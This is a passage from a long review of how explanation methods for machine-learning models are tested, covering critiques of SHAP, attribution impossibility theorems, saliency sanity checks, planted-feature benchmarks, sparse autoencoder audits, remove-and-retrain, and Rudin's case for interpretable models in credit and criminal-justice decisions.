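This avoids impossible files but introduces a different error. Suppose a model uses only income, giving a score of 1 for high and 0 for low. Half of the applicants have high incomes, and they all live in one postcode, where nobody else lives. For an applicant from that postcode, knowing her postcode alone raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, as knowing her income would. The Shapley values are therefore 0.25 for income and 0.25 for postcode, although changing the postcode in her file would never change the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites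 two earlier papers that found the same fault in this version of SHAP.

The attribution to postcode is false as a claim about what the model computes, but it may still be useful to someone who wants to know which facts about applicants correlate with high scores. A tester who wants to avoid both errors needs replacement values that are realistic and don't let one feature stand in for another. No such values exist when two features always occur together.

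### Shapley values against logical guarantees

Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues have argued since 2023 that the Shapley values used in SHAP are wrong in principle, not just hard to estimate. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) includes an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two features, each either 0 or 1. When feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 1.5 if feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 if feature 2 is 0.

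For the input (1,1), the model outputs 1, and the value of feature 1 alone guarantees that output. But if all four inputs are equally likely, SHAP's definition gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 0.25. Learning feature 1's value first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Learning it after feature 2's value lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These two effects cancel, so the only feature that matters for this output appears to have no importance. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for models whose output changes smoothly, and say researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP.

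Their alternative comes from logic. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. ("Smallest" means that no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee.) A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that could change the output if they took other values. In the bank example, the refusal has two abductive explanations, the card payment and the car loan payment, because either one guarantees it. Its one contrastive explanation is both payments together. A feature in no abductive explanation, such as the employment record here, is irrelevant.

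These definitions resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness but are stricter. A sufficiency test replaces the features outside the explanation once and measures how much of the score remains, while an abductive explanation must hold for every possible replacement.

Létoffé and colleagues also use the logical definition to repair Shapley values. They set v(S) to 1 if the values in S guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise, then apply the usual formula. A feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In their two-feature example, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For the bank's refusal, the corrected values are one half for each missed payment and zero for the employment record.

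The critics' case depends on reading a Shapley value of zero as meaning that the feature does not matter. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the trouble arises because Shapley values count every set of features, including some that an explanation should disallow. An obvious objection is that SHAP and logical relevance answer different questions. A SHAP value of zero for feature 1 correctly means that learning the feature neither raises nor lowers the expected output on average, but the output can still depend on it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends the definition of relevance on the grounds that it mirrors one logicians have studied since the 1990s. It adds that some of the failures are visible from the model's function without any such definition.

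The argument succeeds against using SHAP to decide which features a model ignores, as many people do. It does not show that SHAP is wrong about the quantity it defines. The critics also constructed the models in their examples, so the examples prove that misleading values are possible but not that they are common.

The logical approach still requires choosing what to explain. If the bank wants an explanation of the score instead of the refusal, and counts any change of 0.3 or more as a difference, only a missed payment together with the employment record guarantees the output. The corrected values become one sixth for each missed payment and two thirds for the employment record, which was irrelevant to the decision but is now the most important feature. The guarantee also covers every combination of values, including files that no applicant could ever have, so a single impossible file can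 break it and force the explanation to include more features.

Scale is a more serious limit. Fast algorithms can find one abductive explanation for some kinds of model, but for others the problem is computationally hard. Nobody has found a fast exact method for the corrected Shapley values, so Létoffé and colleagues approximate them. For complex models, their software, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, so an explanation that holds for the sample may fail outside it. If few cases in the sample resemble the applicant, a set of features may pass only because the sample contains no counterexample.

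Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of ranking overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two, although their results varied by dataset. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and about 0.7 on another small dataset, but 0.08 or less on the hardest tabular dataset and zero on images of handwritten digits. Low overlap is expected if the two tools measure different things, and it cannot show which is right.

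### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues asked the more practical question of whether a person can use an attribution to work out how the model would respond to a change. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her risk score, or a developer may want to know whether an X-ray model responds to a watermark.

Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a chosen set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's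 slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

The theorem says that for any rule by which someone might read such an attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person might use an attribution to tell whether a model's score rises or falls with income. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of answering correctly for each of these two kinds of model. Tossing a coin gives one half for both, and no way of interpreting the attribution is guaranteed to do better.

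The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, and both give a score of 0.5 to an applicant who earns 40,000 dollars. Around that income, one bank's score rises with income and the other's falls. If both models average 0.4 over past applicants, completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for both. The attribution is only the gap between this applicant's score and the average, so it can't show whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

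The theorem applies only to model families rich enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks. For a plain linear model, most attribution methods give the right answer. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a method it covers can still work well on the models that training usually produces.

Bilodeau and colleagues respond to this with a proof and an experiment. They prove that for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the model's slope in between a quarter and a half of cases. They also trained neural networks on eight datasets, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every comparison. Using the slope instead sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method they compared did well on images, but those results are less telling because they treated each pixel as a feature,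 while people usually read saliency maps by region.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and others, which took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry rules for patients had no effect on the trial's survival results. The theorem means that the attributions alone could not establish this conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion was false. Nor is the theorem an objection to using SHAP only to divide up the gap between one applicant's score and the average score, with a share assigned to each of her features.

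There is a direct way to answer the original question, which is to change the input many times and look at the output. This comes with a guarantee if the model's output cannot change too steeply. Let L be the steepest possible slope, δ the range over which the feature may vary, and ε the smallest change in output that matters. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries will never raise a false alarm about a feature with no effect, and will detect one that has an effect with probability

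1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is one tenth, 22 queries give a 90 per cent chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. In one of the paper's examples, checking whether a model responds to a 5 per cent change in a watermark of ten pixels takes about 20,000 queries. The tester also has to know L, which may be hard to establish for a large network.

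Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the task first and then look for a method that provably performs it. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Haufe and others (2026) also argue for formally specifying what an explanation should achieve. With a formal definition of a correct explanation, researchers could prove a method right or wrong for a stated purpose, but they would still have to find out whether the purpose was sensible and whether users would read the explanation in the intended way.

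### Agreement between explanation methods

When nobody knows the correct explanation, one could check whether several methods agree. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) sets out two conditions for this. First, each method must be robust by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases (or similar models) and different explanations for different ones. Second, different methods with the same goal must agree about a given case, and must not agree when they are explaining different cases.

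The requirement that different cases get different explanations rules out methods whose explanations agree only because they give the same reason for every refusal. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions, because two different applicants may be refused for the same reason, and they let what counts as similar enough depend on the context.

That last choice matters a lot. Suppose the bank has a second applicant who differs from the original one in a single feature, having missed a card payment but not a car loan payment. Both applicants score 0.9. Deleting the missed card payment leaves the original applicant's score unchanged but lowers the second applicant's by 0.6, so explanations of what their scores depend on must differ sharply. If a method gave them similar explanations, it would appear robust, but at least one of the explanations would be unfaithful.

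The same problem arises with similar models. When two features are closely correlated, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) bases a general theorem on this point, but the preprint misreports Bilodeau and colleagues' result as a proof that no method can be both complete and linear.

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. LIME and SHAP both alter inputs, so the same unfamiliar inputs can mislead both. Disagreement also counts against methods less than Schuster and Boge suggest. They rule out comparing methods with different goals, but two methods that both aim to explain a single refusal can still make different claims that are both true, as with {1} and {3}.

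Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness, but argue that consistency is generally the only check available when the right answer is unknown. A tester can avoid this limit by building a model around a rule she already knows and comparing the explanation with that rule.

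## Do explanation methods pass tests with a known answer?

Nobody knows in advance the correct explanation for a bank's real credit model, but researchers can set up cases where they know at least part of the answer. They can scramble a model, so that its explanations ought to change, or plant a feature in the data that the model has to use. Several popular methods have failed such tests, although in some cases later work found that a flaw in the test had caused the failure.

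### Scrambling the model's weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, arranged in layers. Replacing the weights with random numbers makes the network useless, so explanations of its output should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They drew saliency maps for trained image classifiers, then randomised the layers one by one, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. At each step they redrew the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until each had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared these networks' maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

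The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which records how steeply the score changes as each pixel changes, and GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. This fault is hard to spot by eye because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird".

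Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of layers, the outline of the bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions was still similar. But the signs of the attributions became random almost at once, so a correlation that included sign fell to zero. The method therefore passed only if the scorer kept the signs. Signs matter in lending, because an applicant needs to know whether her income counted for or against her.

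The outline survives partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies the model's gradient by each pixel's value, which puts a copy of the picture into the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test without that multiplication. The maps from every method that left the gradients unmodified then changed in response to the scrambling.

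### Disputes over the scoring

A low similarity score is supposed to show that an explanation depends on what the model has learned. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that random noise gets a low score as well. One common measure, the structural similarity index, compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

similarity = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

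Here μ is a patch's average value, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second factor becomes C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to zero when the maps vary a lot. A program that ignored the model and output random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect result.

A tester could catch that program by running it twice on the same model. The same check would not catch the plain gradient, which gives the same map each time, though in many networks that map has much the same statistics as noise. Binder and colleagues think this resemblance to noise is why noisy gradient methods did so well in the original test.

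Their other objection is that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay partly the same when layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether trained or random, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that skip over layers, and randomising one layer of such a network may barely change its output.

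This is a good argument against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when no trained layers were left. Binder and colleagues also tested methods by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and recording the effect on the model's output. Guided Backpropagation still beat several gradient methods on this test, possibly because blurring the main object in a photograph lowers the score of almost any competent classifier, so a map that only traced the object would do well.

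The test's result can also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* re-examined the test in 2021 with images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. It trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each model, and its maps for these models differed visibly from its maps for a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, a correct map can look like an outline, so the original test may have made the method look worse than it is.

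Recent papers still use the test, with varying care. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of HiT, an image classifier, and found that its maps changed a lot when measured by rank correlation but less by Pearson correlation. The paper took the low similarity as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. But low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and maps that depend on the weights can still be wrong.

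*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a clear failure for one of its own methods, SplitLRP. Randomising the last three feed-forward layers of a standard network gave rank correlations of about 1.00 between the old and new maps. Binder and colleagues' argument explains why blank areas should stay blank, but not why the whole ranking should stay the same. The randomised layers turn the detected patterns into a choice of class, so a map that stays the same when they are randomised can hardly show why the model chose one class over another.

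### Planting the answer

The scrambling test can show that an explanation does not depend on the model, but not that it identifies the right features. Testing that requires knowing which features the model uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. A model could learn to use the stamp, much like the hospital's name on the cancer images. People use saliency maps to catch such mistakes, but this works only if the maps highlight the stamp when the model uses it.

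Zhou and colleagues tested this on photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They replaced each photograph's label with one of two new labels, chosen at random with equal odds, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the new labels. They then altered the photographs in one of the two classes, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change of hue. Without using the alteration, a model could do no better than chance on average, so a model with high accuracy had to be using it.

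They trained 100 models, of which 70 per cent reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent. For each of these they calculated

share of attribution = (sum of |attribution| inside the altered region) / (sum of |attribution| over the whole image)

The correct score is close to 100 per cent, but none of the five methods tested reached it consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent when the altered region covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have scored 40 per cent in that case.

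The score is somewhat harsh because it adds up faint values across the whole picture. A map that is brightest on the watermark could still score badly if it had faint values everywhere else. But a doctor looking for an unknown artefact would not know which parts of the map to ignore.

Planting a known answer correctly is difficult. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built image data and models in which some features should matter more than others, and found that some methods were more likely to attribute importance to the wrong features. Zhou and colleagues object that a model can ignore a planted object if the background predicts the label just as well. They also retrained a model from another benchmark, in which the background was supposed to be the only correct explanation for telling dogs from birds. The model could reach high accuracy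 from the animal alone, so the background wasn't necessarily the correct explanation.

A model can also learn from what is missing. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, the model may use only the top and treat an empty space there as evidence for the second class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a watermark could have appeared as part of the right answer, so that an explanation isn't marked wrong for correctly highlighting the empty space.

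All this comes from the difference between what predicts the label in the data and what a particular model uses. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 deal with it in different ways:

- *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 20 features. In the simplest one, only five of them determine the class and the other 15 are noise. A formula gives the correct attribution, but it describes the rule that generated the data, and the trained network may have learned a slightly different one.
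- *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Since the backgrounds do not predict the class, it assumes that the model's decision depends on the shape.
- *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each of its synthetic tables with a model that its developers wrote by hand, so the correct attribution does not depend on what training happened to produce.

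Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, get the answer from the trained model itself. They generate images, tables and time series from which they can remove a part cleanly, without creating an input that looks strange to the model. The true importance of a part is then the change in the model's output when they remove it:

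importance of part S = f(x) − f(x without S)

They tested nine widely used methods this way and report significant limitations in current techniques.

This definition decides in advance what counts as important, which the faithfulness measures left open, and the known answer is only as good as that definition. In the bank example, the Shapley values would be marked wrong and an attribution that credits only the employment record would be marked perfect, even though it doesn't show the applicant either of the missed payments that got her refused.

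Another common complaint is that these tests are too simple. *AttributionLab* (2023) concedes that its synthetic settings may seem primitive next to real data, but defends them as a laboratory check before deployment. This is reasonable if people use the results mainly to reject methods. There is little reason to trust a method in hard cases if it can't find a watermark in an easy one, but even a method that finds the watermark may miss something subtler.

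### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have applied both kinds of test to sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for studying language models. At each layer, a language model represents a word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list while activating only a few of its tens of thousands of units. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for a concept people can recognize, such as legal terms or DNA sequences. To check this automatically, they have a language model describe a unit based on the texts that activate it most, then have a language model use the description to predict which other texts will activate it.

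Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which should contain no learned concepts. In the largest model they tried, with 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions of the features the autoencoders found scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. As a control, they gave every word a new random representation each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

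A likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received. A unit that responds only to the word "contract" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about contracts. Heap and colleagues found that units from random models tended to respond to one or a few words at every layer, while those from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. The usual score didn't show this difference. The gap in scores was larger in small models, and earlier work on one-layer language models had found that the score separated trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models.

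Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Each unit in an autoencoder has a direction, which is the pattern it adds to the rebuilt activations, and a rule for when it becomes active. The researchers kept either the directions or the rules at or near random values and trained the rest. When the directions had to stay close to their random starting points, the autoencoder's description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. It also matched or beat the fully trained one in a test of whether changing units could edit a fact in the model's output, such as the country that Paris is in.

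The "close" directions could still move, however, until their cosine similarity to the starting point was 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, so these units could still learn a good deal. Completely frozen directions did worse on two measures. In one design they rebuilt 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent after full training, and in another their fact-editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But among more than 70,000 units, some will match a concept by luck, and frozen directions matched full training at detecting a concept from a single unit, scoring 0.70 where guessing gives 0.50.

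Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on data with known features. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on the result. When all features were equally common, three of the types rebuilt about 67 per cent of the variation but found almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, which strictly fixes the number of active units, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, TopK found 43 per cent and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones. The planted features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. In a smaller experiment with well-chosen settings, Heap and colleagues recovered planted features almost perfectly.

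If random autoencoders can score well, the scores need testing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the field's standard set of tests. He repeated each measure on the same autoencoder with different random seeds and tracked the scores during training. He also checked three of the measures, and a variant of one, against known correct answers in synthetic data.

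Two of the six measures failed more than one check. Both measure what happens to a simple classifier when the tester switches off the units most relevant to a concept. With 500 units switched off, both scores fell during training, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. The most reliable measure is how well a few units can identify a concept, tested across 113 datasets. Korznikov and colleagues used a version that covers five.

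Even good measures had trouble with the comparisons researchers usually make. Chanin trained four close variants of one design from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, an autoencoder could rebuild activations well and still find almost none of the planted features. On several other scores, each seed produced a different best variant, so the result of a single comparison would mostly be due to chance.

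The measures for feature attributions have similar problems. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 of them. They also cite several audits which found that many common measures are unreliable or give unstable results across experiments. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that none of the three faithfulness measures it tested predicted well whether an explanation was useful in practice.

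### Removing features and retraining

Planting a known answer in real data changes the problem. Deletion tests can be run on real data, but their results depend on what replaces the deleted features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on two common deletion tests depends heavily on the replacement, such as noise or a realistic fill. Pictures with parts blanked out are also unfamiliar to the model, like the impossible loan files.

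Hooker and others proposed a way round the second problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their procedure, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a set percentage of the highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model of the same design on the altered images.
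4. Measure how much accuracy it loses compared with a model trained on the originals.

The new model was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so a loss of accuracy cannot be due to their unfamiliarity. If accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels probably contained information that the model needed. Hooker and others tested the procedure on artificial data with correct, random and reversed rankings of the features, and it identified the reversed ranking as poor.

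*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been deleted. Deleting pixels that GradCAM ranked highly reduced accuracy more.

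GradCAM's lead may reflect the shape of its maps as much as their accuracy. Its maps are smooth, so deleting the parts of an image they mark brightest removes whole patches. With a speckled map, deletion removes scattered pixels, which the model can often fill in from their neighbours. In the 2021 experiment, smoothing another method's maps improved that method's score to about GradCAM's level. Smoothing adds no information about the model, so at least part of GradCAM's lead probably came from smoothness.

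Retraining also means that the test measures a new model, while the explanation describes the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result reflects which features are important in the dataset more than it reflects the model under study. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that the result concerns the model's overall accuracy, not any specific prediction. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her is asking about a specific prediction by the original model, which is not what the test measures.

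A test that deletes a feature and retrains the model can reject a correct explanation, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Suppose income and postcode predict default equally well, and the bank's model uses only income. An accurate attribution ranks income first. But when the tester deletes income and retrains, the new model uses postcode and is just as accurate, so the attribution fails the test. Hooker and others also note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone.

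A false explanation can also do well on this test. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the accuracy the retrained model can reach depends on how much information about the class the altered images contain. An attribution that picked out the most informative pixels in the dataset would therefore score well even if the original model had ignored them. Retraining is a reasonable way to find out which measurements to stop collecting, but a poor way to check the reason given for a refusal.

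### Stability and disagreement

Testing stability or agreement is simpler, because the tester only has to compare explanations with one another. Interpreting the result is much harder.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations change when a model receives ages in bands instead of exact numbers. The switch mostly changed LIME's attributions less than rerunning LIME did, while it changed SHAP's by more than SHAP's own random variation. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's from run to run, so noise may have hidden a real effect and made LIME look more robust than it is. When the bands altered the model's output, SHAP's attribution to age tended to change with it (a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76), while LIME's hardly did (about 0.10). LIME's weak response might be legitimate, because LIME estimates a local slope and can assign a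 change in the overall level of the output to another part of its formula. It might also come from a flaw in how LIME makes its estimates, and the experiment could not distinguish between the two.

An explanation method with no random variation can still give different reasons for the same decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8 per cent all three did. An exact version of SHAP gave identical attributions in repeated runs on the same model, so chance cannot explain the differences. Each explanation may be true of its own model. But an auditor might find sex among the top three features of one credit model and not of another that makes the same decision, and the official reasons given to an applicant would depend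 on which model the bank had bought.

Different explanation methods also often disagree about the same model. Krishna and others named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84 per cent of the data scientists they interviewed encountered it in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable.

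As in the bank example, the methods' explanations may differ and both be true. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore proposes checks to make before treating a difference as a real disagreement. The tester first confirms that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, and treat missing features alike. She then estimates each method's random error by running it with a larger computing budget.

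If a disagreement survives all the checks, at least one explanation is wrong, but the tester still doesn't know which. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) observes that practitioners have little concrete evidence for deciding which explanation, if any, to trust. It proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This may make the model easier to explain, but agreement is then weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the model was trained to produce it.

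Stability has the same weakness, since a stable explanation can still be wrong. In the two-feature example from the debate over Shapley values, exact SHAP always gives a score of zero to the only feature that matters. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the original scrambling test destroyed the model they were supposed to explain. People can also deliberately produce misleading explanations.

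### What a pass supports

Finding a planted watermark in a ResNet-34 network trained on bird photographs shows only that a method can find that kind of mark in that network and those photographs. The result may not carry over to a different mark, since Zhou and colleagues found that no method detected all their alterations equally well. Guided Backpropagation failed on ordinary photographs but passed on pictures with two objects. For this reason, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) runs the scrambling test on particular combinations of detector and explanation method instead of relying on results from image classifiers.

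An explanation method's failures generalise somewhat better to other data than its passes. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) ran its randomisation tests on the dataset that had given the best explanations in its other experiments, on the grounds that a method that failed there would probably fail on harder data. By the same reasoning, a pass there is weak evidence that a method would pass on harder data.

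To claim that its credit explanations are faithful, a vendor therefore needs to test them on its own type of model and on data like the bank's. It could take past loan files, assign the outcomes at random, add a feature that predicts them, retrain the model, and check whether the explanations identify that feature. The vendor would know the right answer for this retrained copy because it changed the data, but it would not know the right answer for the model that scores applicants, which learned from the original files.

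## Are models built to be interpretable a safer basis for the claim?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment should use interpretable models, because an interpretable model is its own explanation. She also argues that researchers should stop trying to explain black boxes in such cases.

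Rudin's main argument, an early version of the dilemma in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, is that an explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell which. Even an explanation that closely matches the black box's predictions can give false reasons for them. US courts use tools that predict re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. A second model could reproduce those predictions with a rule about race, although the original never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted its own model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool, and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

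The argument holds against explanations meant to replace the whole model. A statement about a single decision can be exactly true and still much simpler than the model. In the earlier bank example, "the missed card payment alone was enough for a refusal" is exact, but no bank could score its applicants with it. Rudin's practical point still holds. With a black box, somebody has to establish that each such statement is true, and the tests of post-hoc methods show how hard that is.

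She also argues that simple models are less prone to clerical error. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

### What a reader can check

Rudin gives an example of a complete model that an algorithm called CORELS found in court data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
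2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

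A defendant can check a good deal about the model without running an experiment. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. The prediction for the man changes when he turns 21. The model does not directly use race or the seriousness of the current charge. If a clerk recorded four prior offences instead of three, the defendant can see that the mistake changed the result.

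Other models of this kind add up points. One that Rudin describes gives a point for being 18 to 24 at release and up to three for earlier arrests, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a 50 per cent risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73 per cent. A judge who knows something the score leaves out can see which factors the score already counts before she combines the two.

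Readers can't tell from either model how often it is right, because that takes data on new cases. Both predict arrests, and arrest records depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. The four rules leave out race but use prior offences, which correlate with race in all of Rudin's datasets. They also use sex explicitly, and people who understand the first rule can still disagree about whether it is fair.

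### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that models for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as income or age, can be readable without being less accurate, though many researchers assume otherwise. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and her team gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. In a 2018 contest to explain a black box that predicted credit defaults, interpretable models performed as well as the black box. She also reports that the four rules above have error rates similar to those of COMPAS, but this is weaker evidence because she describes COMPAS as secret rather than complicated.

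Her theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If there are many good models, at least one of them is probably simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops this formally. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noise makes the effect more likely, and that data about people tend to be noisy. For example, whether someone is arrested again may depend on whether she happens to find a job. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concedes that the effect may be weaker in problems without noise. The argument is therefore a good reason to look for a simple model of loan defaults, but it gives little reason to expect one for recognising faces, where there is less noise.

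*Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) points out that having so many good models also makes it hard to draw conclusions from any one of them. Here too, the reasons a refused applicant gets depend on which model the bank chose. Rudin considers the choice an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but a bank could just as easily pick the one whose reasons look best to a regulator.

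Many comparisons support Rudin on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding from the 2000s that simple models often reach more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. More recent work favours additive models, which fit a curve for each feature and add up the results. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kruschel and others in which seven additive models were competitive with five black boxes on 20 datasets. The paper's own additive model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on 300 datasets. It also lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading black box built from many decision trees, on kinds of case missing from the training data.

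The average hides large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets, with 1 as a perfect score. On one dataset, logistic regression (a formula of weighted features) scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a black box built from trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, although a decision tree reached 0.932. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be interpretable, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven. But it gets its readable units from a sparse autoencoder, so its readability depends on whether the descriptions of those units are accurate.

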